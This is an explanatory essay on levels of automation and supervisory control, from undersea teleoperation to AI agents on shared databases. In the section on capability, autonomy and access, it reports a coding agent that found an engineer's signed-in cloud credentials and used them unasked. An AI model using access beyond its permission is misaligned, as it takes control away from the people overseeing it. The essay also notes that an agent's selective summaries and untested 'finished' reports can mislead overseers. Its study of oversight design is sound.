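# Levels of Automation and Adjustable Autonomy as Guides to How Much Independence AI Agents Should Have

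## Human supervision of robots and AI agents: the background

A level of automation is a step on a scale from full human control to full machine control. Each level specifies how a decision or action is divided between the person and the machine. Adjustable autonomy means that this division can change during the work. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, and since about 2000 they have also built teams of robots and software that pass authority back and forth with a person. Both ideas are now relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records.

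From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that search underground. Teams could send any number of robots into an unfamiliar course to look for hidden objects. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) reports that the rules allowed only one person to command the robots or look at their data during the run. This person was the operator, meaning someone who supervises a machine and may override it. DARPA wanted to limit human intervention and so push teams towards more autonomous robots. In the early rounds, the operator for the team that eventually won had to use different computers for different robots. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the team moved control of all its robots to a single computer for the final.

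An employee who sets three AI agents to work on her company's customer database is also a single operator supervising several machines, and she also sees only part of what they do. One agent merges duplicate records, another corrects addresses, and the third changes the credit terms of customers who pay late. But her colleagues are reading and editing the same records, and a wrong merge may reach an invoice before she has opened the log. In the contest, a robot that takes a wrong passage only delays its own team or, at worst, is lost. The database is also a shared system, a computer system in which several people or agents can change the same data or resources, so nobody has sole command of it as one person did of the robots.

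Human supervision of a machine raises two questions: how much may the machine do before a person must agree, and how useful is the person's power to override it? The second question gets less attention, perhaps because nearly every machine has a stop button. An override is a human command that stops, reverses or replaces what the machine is doing. Its usefulness depends on how soon the operator notices a mistake and how much she can still undo once the command takes effect.

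### Supervisory control

Both of these operators are doing what engineers call supervisory control. The operator sets goals and watches, and a computer handles the moment-to-moment work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict definition. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as a gripper) and surroundings.

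A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing the result with the goal, and acting. Under direct control, a person is part of that cycle. She sees that a mechanical arm has drifted to the left, pushes the joystick to the right, and looks again. Under supervisory control, the computer runs this inner loop alone and the person works in a slower, outer one. A household thermostat is a simple example. Someone chooses a temperature, and the device switches the heating on and off to maintain it.

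Sheridan and Hennessy divide the outer loop into five activities: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. The operator makes small adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring, returns from intervening to giving new instructions less often, and applies lessons to planning over much longer periods. The model for this arrangement was an office, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed action and report back a summary.

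Summaries leave things out, and Sheridan and Hennessy accept that an operator cannot follow every event in a complex system. They also allow a looser definition of supervisory control, which includes a computer that turns a command into detailed actions without checking what actually happened. Because the operator sees and acts only through the computer, she may be unable to tell whether it checks its results. An AI agent's report that a job is finished raises the same problem, because it looks much the same whether or not the agent tested its work.

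AI agents can nonetheless fit the strict definition quite well. A coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again without the person's involvement. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of developers who run several such agents at once, uses supervisory control theory to describe the developers' work. The fit is weakest in how the goal is specified. A thermostat's goal is a number, while an agent's is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, so the agent may run its inner loop perfectly and still work towards something the operator did not mean.

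### Why it began with remote machines

Supervisory control began as a way to handle communication delays. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered how a person on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the moon or beyond. Existing manipulators were close to their operators, who often moved them through direct linkages. In space, commands and their results would arrive late, and the operator could not see the surroundings directly. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a remote unit with a computer that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that laboratory experiments had already shown the problem with delay by 1965, and that the lunar craft Surveyor then encountered it on a real mission.

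The same problem arose under the sea. In 1966 a remotely operated vehicle recovered a hydrogen bomb from the seabed off Palomares in Spain, after the crewed submersible Alvin had become entangled while marking the bomb. In *Superman*, a 1979 MIT report on a system for supervising an undersea arm, Brooks and Sheridan treat this recovery as the moment when remote vehicles proved useful. Within a decade the number in use had grown from a handful to more than 50. Most trailed a cable, and its weight and drag seriously hindered them at great depth or when they had to move freely. The alternative was to communicate by sound.

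Sound travels slowly through water and carries little data. Brooks and Sheridan estimate one second of delay for every 1,600 metres of depth and a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second, a hundredth of their figure for an optical fibre. A coarse television picture, 128 by 128 points, took two seconds to assemble at the surface. At 1,600 metres, an operator who moved the arm slightly would therefore wait one second for the command to arrive, another for the first of the picture to come back and two more for the rest, or four seconds in all to see the effect. People cope with this delay by moving a little, then stopping and waiting to look. Experiments on space manipulation had found that delay could multiply the time for a task by four or more. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, describes steering a vehicle manually with slow pictures as practically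 impossible in some conditions, unless the display also predicts where the vehicle is going.

Supervisory control gets around this by sending fewer, richer messages. Instead of a stream of joystick movements, the operator sends one coded instruction, such as to fetch a tool, and the remote computer works out the movements using its own sensors. If the link fails, the vehicle can carry on with the task, stop, or return to the surface. Brooks and Sheridan thought a person was still needed, because machine vision was costly and unreliable and they expected it to stay that way for years. The sensible division was to automate what engineers understood and could predict, and leave the rest to the operator. A year earlier, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had reviewed the whole subject in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which also introduced the ten-level scale of automation.

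Supervisory control also had advantages when there was no delay. Brooks and Sheridan tried their system with no delay and a clear view, and it still outperformed every form of manual control they tested except one, in which the operator moved a replica of the arm and felt the forces on it. Sheridan adds that a computer at the site can react in time to prevent a collision or a dropped object when a distant person cannot. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) ends its history with one person supervising several remote machines, each with its own computer.

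Operators of AI agents seldom have to contend with a slow link. The employee with the database can see a change almost as soon as an agent makes it, if she is looking, but she reads more slowly than the agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced between 34 and 47 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one), while an average adult reads about five. Unlike the undersea operator, who waited for the machine, the employee can fall behind, so the agent must either wait for her or continue without her.

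### What an override consists of

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of an override is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. The override works because the attendant is watching, the doors are slow, and reopening them puts everything back as it was.

Taking over from the computer was already harder with Brooks's undersea arm. The operator could stop the computer quickly by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick, but taking over took longer. The computer had moved the remote arm, so the replica in the operator's hand no longer matched it, and the system had to remove the mismatch before the operator could safely resume manual work.

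With an AI agent, the command has to do more. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on such agents, argues that the person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, withdraw the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. In the database, a pause alone would leave several hundred wrongly merged records as they were, with colleagues still working from them. The review also points out that the stage at which a person checks the work limits which errors she can catch. Someone who approves a general plan cannot spot a wrong value in one of the commands that later carry it out.

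### Capability, autonomy and access

Arguments about how independent an AI agent should be often run together three properties that can vary separately. Capability is what the machine can do. Autonomy is what it may do without asking. Access is what it can reach, which for software means the files, accounts and computers that its credentials open. (Credentials are the passwords, keys and signed-in sessions by which a computer system recognises who is acting.)

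Autonomy depends in turn on permission. A permission allows an agent to take certain actions, and it comes from a person or organisation entitled to give it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term principal for whoever grants the permission, and authorisation for keeping the agent within it. If the agent starts other agents, they should generally receive only some of its permissions. A permission may carry a condition, such as requiring the agent to ask first. The agent's autonomy covers only the actions it may take unconditionally.

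The agent that merges customer records can probably write a command that deletes the entire table, though its instructions may forbid any deletion without approval. Whether the database would accept the command depends only on the account the agent is using. The search robots, by contrast, had a good deal of autonomy inside the course but could not act outside it.

How much independence an AI agent has can differ greatly from how much it can handle. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in February 2026 that in the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would be expected to cause jumps, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. The Decoder, a technology news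 site, compared this with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the time, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure measures human effort and Anthropic's measures the machine's running time, so the size of the gap cannot be calculated from them. Running time is also an imperfect measure of authority, since an agent can work for an hour on steps that its operator approved at the start. Still, the direction of Anthropic's finding seems right, in that people were handing more over to the agent and new models alone do not explain the increase.

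A less noticeable problem is that an agent can have access to an account without having permission to use it. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a company laptop. The agent needed details of the firm's cloud computing account, found that the engineer was already signed in, and used those credentials. The story comes from a deployment by HYPR, a company with a product to promote, so it is little more than an illustration. But an agent would not need to be unusually capable, or to break a rule, to do the same thing. The engineer had never decided whether the agent was allowed to use the account.

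Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, think such gaps are common. People state the result they want from an agent much more explicitly than they state who may decide what along the way. Their example is a personal assistant with access to its owner's calendar and email. It may be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, although its access lets it do both. Requiring approval for everything would not solve the problem, because constant requests for confirmation would make the assistant useless.

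A rule that exists only in an agent's instructions works as long as the agent interprets and follows it correctly. If the agent's account has no permission to delete records, the agent cannot delete them with that account even when it has misunderstood its instructions. Many products now offer permission modes, settings that determine which actions need approval, but these modes may not restrict what the agent can access.

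### Supervision in late 2026

Agents now work for long stretches, often several at a time, and many act through the accounts of the people who started them. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers in their own organisation who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions going. Participants' maximum was generally between three and eight, though one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, they estimated that they spent 45 percent of their coding time running parallel sessions. The study recruited people who already worked this way, so these figures don't measure how common the practice is. Even with their experience, participants missed the moment when an agent stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

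*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and how reversible the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Somebody then has to choose those points, and Mirsky and colleagues add that the person may be slow to reply and some of the actions may already be under way by the time she does, a difficulty the undersea engineers would have recognised.

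## The ten-level scale and the four stages of automation

Anyone choosing the points at which a person decides can describe them with the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table filled three pages, with columns for what the person does and what the computer does, and arrows between them. The table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that later users often forgot.

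Most people now know the scale from a shorter list, with one line per level, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, give the ten levels in wording closer to the original. Paraphrased, the two versions compare as follows:

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
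| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the computer a decision to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer presents the full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and recommends one, which the person may ignore | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
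| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person early enough to stop it comfortably | The person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did | The same |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The same |
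| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | The computer reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and, if it does, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Some of these differences come from shortening, but others change what a level means. In the 1978 version, the computer carries out the work even at level 1, apparently because the scale was about who decides. In the 2000 list, the person at level 1 both decides and does the work. A program that lists several options and recommends one is at level 3 in the older version and closer to level 4 in the newer. At level 6, the person used to have ample time to stop the computer and now has limited time, which weakens the person's position considerably.

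Later adaptations have also changed the numbering. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a scheme for organising work with generative AI, puts human approval at level 4 and human veto at level 5, each one step below its usual place, so at its level 6 the machine acts and then informs the person. The scheme also has a reversed scale, in which a person makes the decision and an AI system may approve or veto it. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), a single level covers a computer that narrows the options, recommends one and carries it out on approval. A claim that a product works "at level 6" therefore means little without the scale's definition of that level.

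### Approval, veto and report

The levels that matter most for override begin at level 5, where the machine acts only after a person approves, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time, the veto window. The machine therefore acts even if the person is away, whereas at level 5 it would wait for approval.

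At level 7, the human learns of an action only after the machine has taken it, so she can only reverse it or limit the damage. At level 8, she is told only if she asks. At levels 9 and 10, the machine decides whether to tell her anything useful. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* matches several of these levels to common phrases in discussions of AI: a human "in the loop" approves, a human "on the loop" can veto, and a human "near the loop" receives a report.

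The original table breaks the scale's levels down into elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues notice that there is no element for stopping, although level 6 plainly depends on one. The scale therefore covers permission to begin but not commands to interrupt work already under way.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force, distinguishes override authority from inform authority, and Level 7 could describe either. The supervisor is told about the plan under both, but only override authority lets her step in, which she may do at any point. For the employee whose agent has just reported merging 900 records, the difference is whether she has a command that separates them again.

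### From one number to four

The ten levels describe who makes a choice and who carries it out, but not who gathered the facts behind it. Suppose two programs each suggest one pair of customer records to merge and leave the decision to an employee. The first lets her search the whole customer table herself, while the second reads the table for her and shows her only its conclusion. Both programs are at level 4 in the 2000 list, even though with the second she depends on the machine for everything she knows about the choice.

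Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one. A smoke alarm is highly automated in the first two stages, since it senses smoke and treats it as a sign of fire, but it leaves the response to whoever hears it. A heat-activated sprinkler automates all four stages.

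The numbered scale fits the later stages best. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies the ten points to deciding and acting. For gathering and analysing, the 2000 model has a range from low to high without numbered steps, so other researchers have had to define the steps themselves. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey of how fair people think it is to automate parts of a judge's work, does this for information gathering. At the low grade, the computer collects and displays material and offers filters. At the intermediate grade, it also highlights what is relevant, and at the high grade, it filters and ranks what the person sees. At the full grade, it does all of this without displaying anything.

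The survey grades analysis similarly. At the low grade, the computer makes predictions and the person interprets them. At the intermediate grade, the computer also interprets them, while the person follows along in case something unusual happens.

Those grades make it possible to profile two quite different systems, both invented but plausible today. In the first, four robots search an evacuated office building for the source of a chemical leak, with one operator outside. In the second, an AI agent removes duplicate customer records from a company's shared database, supervised by the employee who started it.

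| Stage | Robot team | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the robots aim their own sensors and send the readings they rank highest | High: the agent searches 40,000 records and shows the pairs it ranks as most alike |
| Analysing it | Intermediate: software maps the likely spread of the chemical, and the operator checks the map | Intermediate: the agent estimates whether each pair is one customer and gives reasons, which the employee checks |
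| Choosing an action | Level 6: a robot announces the next room and enters unless the operator objects within ten seconds | Level 6: the agent lists 900 merges and starts unless the employee objects within ten minutes |
| Carrying it out | Full: the robot drives itself | Full: the agent changes the records itself |

### The same profile, a different risk

The two systems have identical profiles under the 2000 wording of level 6, but their mistakes are very different. A robot that enters the wrong room loses a few minutes.

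The agent finds a father and son with the same name at the same address and mistakes them for one customer. It moves the son's orders into the father's record and deletes the son's. That afternoon, a colleague in sales corrects a telephone number in the merged record, and in the evening the billing system sends the father an invoice for both men's orders. By the next morning, nobody can undo the merge just by restoring the old records, because that would also erase the colleague's correction. Someone has to work out which orders belong to whom and apologise to the father for the invoice.

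What each machine controls is part of the explanation. Miller argues that automation can increase in three ways: the machine takes on a broader task, needs less approval, or controls more resources. An assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who must ask above $100, even if both book the same kind of trip. Sheridan's levels mainly measure the need for approval. The robots control their own time and batteries, while the agent controls a table on which several departments depend. Miller adds that a subordinate may have to coordinate with others before using some shared resources. Level 6 does not require the agent to check whether sales or billing is using a record before merging it.

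The harm from a mistake depends not only on resources but also on where the machine is working and who else is there. If people were trapped in the office building, the robot's few lost minutes could be far worse than any invoice, even though the robots, their tasks and their levels would be unchanged.

Another problem is that the level depends on what counts as one step. If the employee approves the instruction to clean up the duplicates, and the agent then makes 900 merges and reports them, the whole job is at level 5. Each merge is at level 7, because she hears of it only afterwards. Johnson and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race through a mock town. The cars counted as fully autonomous on the course, though they could not have gone out to buy groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. An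 agent's level is therefore informative only if the step it applies to is also given, and "one merge" is a much more useful step than "the clean-up".

### Choosing the levels

The risk of a mistake becomes relevant in the 2000 model's procedure for choosing levels, which *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes. For each stage, the designer proposes a level and asks whether it would change the person's mental workload, make her complacent, let her skills decline or reduce her situation awareness. Situation awareness is her grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. If the harmful effects are too great, the designer adjusts the level and checks again.

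The designer then considers the secondary criteria, which are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions or actions. The designer may change the level again based on these criteria. The process is the same for all four stages.

The model probably puts automation's effects on people before reliability because its central premise is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A machine's reliability figure alone doesn't measure whether the person working with it can still recognise an error and correct it.

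In the database, the hardest stage to set a level for is choosing which records to merge. At level 5, with separate approval for each pair and 20 seconds to read it, 900 pairs would take five hours, and few people would read the last hundred as carefully as the first. Level 7 would remove nearly all of that work, but the employee would soon have little idea of what was in her table. A reasonable compromise is that the agent could merge at level 7 when two records share a tax number, an email address and a postal address, and ask for approval otherwise. If 800 pairs met that test, the remaining 100 would take her a little over half an hour.

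The secondary criteria then apply to the 800 clear pairs. If the agent were wrong about one in 200, it would make four bad merges. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm they would do. It probably is for customers who have bought nothing in years. For customers with unpaid invoices, the designer might go back to level 5, or make the agent keep the original records so that a bad merge is easy to undo. Keeping the records leaves the level unchanged and may reduce the risk more than going back to level 5 would.

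This kind of division is compatible with the older work. Miller's example is an uncrewed aircraft that photographs a target. Its automation might need approval to take off, have full authority to fly to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

The procedure does not settle how much extra workload is worth accepting for more awareness, and reducing workload often reduces awareness too. Tsamados and colleagues say that proper guidance on fitting the original ten levels to different settings is lacking. Shared systems raise a more specific problem, because the primary criteria concern the person who works with the machine, while in the database example the salespeople and the accounts department also rely on the records. A level could suit the employee and still leave her colleagues not knowing why a customer has disappeared from the records.

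### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the agent offers only one option and asks the employee whether to merge record A into record B. This looks like level 5, since nothing happens without her approval. But record C may be a better match for A, and she can't choose it if she doesn't know it exists. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when the machine can filter the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* describes level 4 as a robot's proposal that the person remains free to replace with another choice. She can do that only if she can think of an alternative. The robot operator has a floor plan and can point to a different door, but the employee can only answer yes or no.

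The level at the decision stage is therefore correct, but it is misleading unless the levels at the earlier stages are given too. Offering a few options would help a little. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software that people and programs use jointly to explore data, and 20 of 36 systems in it offered a few options. But a short list has also been filtered, and someone who sees three candidates may be less inclined to look for others than someone who sees one.

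A veto window can be too short to use, as in the database example. In ten minutes, at 20 seconds a pair, the employee can check only 30 of the 900 merges before the agent starts. She could reject the whole list, but she would be refusing work she hadn't examined. This arrangement is still level 6 under the 2000 wording, which requires only that she have a limited time to object, but it doesn't qualify under the 1978 wording, which required the computer to inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it". For the 870 pairs she never reaches, the arrangement amounts to level 7.

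The older wording seems better here. It makes the level depend on whether the person can intervene, so the designer has to estimate how long that person needs to notice the announcement, understand it and respond. Miller warns that a waiting period does not guarantee that the person will intervene in time, or that intervening won't destabilise the system. For example, an operator who halts the agent halfway through a merge may leave the orders moved but the old record not yet deleted.

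A machine can do everything level 7 requires even if nobody reads its reports. An agent that writes each merge to a log is at level 7, but if the employee opens the log only when a customer complains, she is in the position of someone supervising at level 8. If she never opens it, the report makes no difference to her. Both versions of the scale specify what the machine reports to the person, but not whether she sees it. A designer who wants level 7 in practice has to put the report where the employee will see it and keep it short enough to read.

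Shortening the report creates another problem, because an agent that condenses 900 merges into two sentences must leave out nearly everything, and it chooses what to keep. In the 1978 wording, a computer that decides what to tell the person is at level 9. The 2000 wording of that level concerns only whether the computer reports, so an agent that always sends a summary would stay at level 7, however selective the summary was. The summary goes to the employee who started the agent, and the colleague in sales who is about to telephone the son gets no report at any level of the scale.

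## What the levels predict, and the case against using them

A designer who sets a level of automation for each stage needs to know how that choice will affect the operator. The best-known prediction is that more automation improves performance and reduces the operator's workload while it works, but makes her worse at noticing a failure and taking over. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate than a less automated one, but its errors should do more damage.

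The proposed cause is a loss of situation awareness. When a task is automated, the operator turns her attention to other tasks and checks the automated one less often, so she may not know what state it is in when she suddenly has to take over. People also tend to remember what they have produced themselves better than what someone has given them, so an operator who chooses each action probably has a better idea of how the work stands than one who watches a machine choose.

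If this account is right, the drawback comes from the same source as the benefit, and a more reliable machine won't necessarily remove it. The machine would fail less often, but the operator would also have less reason to keep watching it.

### Experiments on the trade-off

Endsley and Kaber tested several ways of dividing work between a person and a computer in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people carried out a simulated control task with changing conditions. The experimenters split the task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. They also made the automation fail several times to measure how well people recovered.

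Automating the implementation helped performance most, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been handling implementation. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Results were worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.

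The experiment therefore supports the predicted trade-off better than it supports lost awareness as the cause. People recovered less well when they stopped carrying out the actions themselves, but their awareness improved when they no longer chose which actions to take. Lack of recent practice at the controls might explain the poor recovery equally well.

A later experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley fits the whole account more closely. It used a telerobot, a remotely operated robot with some computer control, to handle nuclear materials. As automation increased, routine performance improved slightly and workload fell considerably, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

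Single experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. Wickens and colleagues therefore rely on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which covered 18 studies. It ranked the systems within each study by degree of automation (the "DOA" of the later paper's title). A system ranked higher if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, or if it automated a later stage as well. This method doesn't clearly rank some pairs, such as a system that analyses information fully but chooses nothing and one that does a little of both, but none of the 18 studies required such a comparison.

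The meta-analysis then compared each ranking with the results, using Kendall's tau, a number between −1 and +1. For every pair of systems, the calculation asks whether the more automated one also scored higher on the measure in question. Tau is the number of pairs in which it did, minus the number in which it scored lower, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. If recovery gets worse at each step through three systems, all three pairs go the wrong way and tau is −1. The averages across studies were:

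| Measure | Average tau | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after a breakdown, working manually | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The benefit for routine performance is the best supported of these results. The workload figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the awareness figure narrowly met it. Results also varied between studies, with workload falling as automation increased in six, staying the same in four and rising in two. Findings on partly automated cars are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found about the same workload as in manual driving.

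The awareness figure is also weak because the meta-analysis counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as signs of lost awareness. That inference is reasonable, but it means that some of the evidence for lost awareness is also evidence of the failures it is supposed to cause. A separate measure of what people knew just before the failure would be more convincing.

The most influential finding concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared systems on either side of this step, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where manual recovery is a serious concern.

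The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and Manzey. Endsley and Kaber also found a contrary result, in which awareness rose when the computer did the selecting. The advice may well be right, but there is little evidence for a sharp boundary at this step.

Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. It can show that recovery got worse, but not whether by two seconds or two hours, and a designer needs to know which. Suppose automation saves five minutes on each successful job but adds two hours to recovery from each failure. With one failure in 100 jobs, it saves 495 minutes and adds 120. With five failures, it saves 475 minutes and adds 600. The trade-off exists in both cases, but the automation saves time overall only in the first.

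### Professional operators

Students took part in all but four of the 18 studies. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the results therefore apply to simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, not to complex workplaces. They looked at the four exceptions separately. The study of air traffic controllers found no relation between automation and any of the measures. Airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation, but their study contributed nothing else to the analysis. The other two studies tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise or only partly within it, and in one of these studies, routine performance got worse as automation increased.

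Four studies are too few to show that the trade-off doesn't apply to professionals, but they do show that designers can learn little about professionals from the meta-analysis.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness was predicted to fall as the degree of automation increased, but it rose. Workload and the crews' handling of failures did not change noticeably.

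*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports similar results from two other nuclear simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without any measurable effect on awareness, workload or the response to failures. Most of its participants were engineers, though, and they worked alone instead of in crews. In the other, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers found 17 moments in the records when operators had probably lost track of the plant. Plant experts examined these moments but did not find the expected drop in performance.

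Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment with licensed crews did not properly test their prediction, which concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or recommends a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the computerised procedure system kept working. They think it quite plausible that a working aid would help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and that a more automated aid would help more.

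They also object to the measure of awareness. It asked operators how important various plant readings were, but a well-trained operator might know that a valve's position matters without having looked at the panel to see whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show one side of the trade-off. With only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference in how they handled failures.

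Jamieson and Skraaning can partly defend the awareness measure. The same questionnaire had picked up differences between scenarios, and other experiments in their laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects. But a questionnaire can distinguish between scenarios and still fail to measure whether operators know the current state of the plant.

The crews' ratings are harder to dismiss. With more automation, operators reported more problems from being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the automation. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning count both ratings as support for the trade-off, though they give more weight to the performance measures. Ratings can be mistaken, but these came from licensed professionals describing the problem in dispute. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces, which seems right. The experiment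 weakens the claim that the trade-off is universal, but it doesn't establish that trained crews avoid it.

### Difficulties in practice

Levels could be a poor design tool even if the trade-off is real. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that wrote fixed levels of cockpit automation into their policies, then dropped the levels after some experience with them. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, and the combinations do not form a single scale from less to more automation. The new policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

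Engineers who automate oil drilling reached a similar view. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. One show of hands is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried the idea in daily work.

A study in a nuclear simulator shows how hard it is to measure a level of automation. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from the simulator's records. They counted how often and for how long the automatic devices had acted, and in some formulas subtracted the operators' manual interventions. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. This is a serious problem for assigning one level to a whole job, but much less so for assigning one to a single decision,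 as the 1978 table did.

The best-known official criticism came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes its reasoning. The Board objected to development roadmaps that treated the levels as stages for a vehicle to advance through. A military mission contains many functions, some running at the same time. Each can have its own division of work between person and computer, and that division can change during the mission. A vehicle as a whole therefore has no level, and reaching a higher one makes no sense as a goal. The Board recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels.

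War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* points out that published sets of levels rarely match and gives this as a reason for the Board's decision. The Board's argument works well against roadmaps based on levels, but it does not show that levels are useless for individual functions. The Board's own chapter on satellites comes close to using them when it separates a satellite's mission from its routine upkeep and describes degrees of autonomy from limited to full.

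Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels may not be in any consistent order. They divide "autonomy" into self-sufficiency, roughly what a machine can do, and self-directedness, roughly what it may do without asking. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their controllers allowed, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. They were fairly high on self-sufficiency and low on self-directedness, so it isn't obvious where they belong on a single scale. An organisation can therefore err by holding back a machine that could do the work or by giving freedom to one that couldn't.

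### What person and machine need from each other

Johnson and colleagues raise a deeper objection to levels. They observe that many methods for combining people and machines, including supervisory control and adjustable autonomy, use levels to decide who should do which task. They want designers to instead work out how the person and the machine depend on each other.

Their argument, which Bradshaw and colleagues develop further, begins with the claim that automating a task changes the work that remains. A person who no longer does the task may have to set up the machine, check it and fit her own work around it. The person and the machine therefore depend on each other during the work. The person must be able to see what the machine is doing, understand why, predict what it will do next and redirect it when something goes wrong. They add that a level specifies who decides and who acts but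 leaves out nearly all of this. Choosing a level may therefore settle very little of what makes the joint work succeed.

An agent at level 5 must wait for the employee's approval before it merges records in the customer database, but level 5 doesn't require it to show her the unpaid invoices or her colleagues' latest changes, which she needs to judge the merge. The agent also needs information from her, since she may know that two customers with the same address are father and son.

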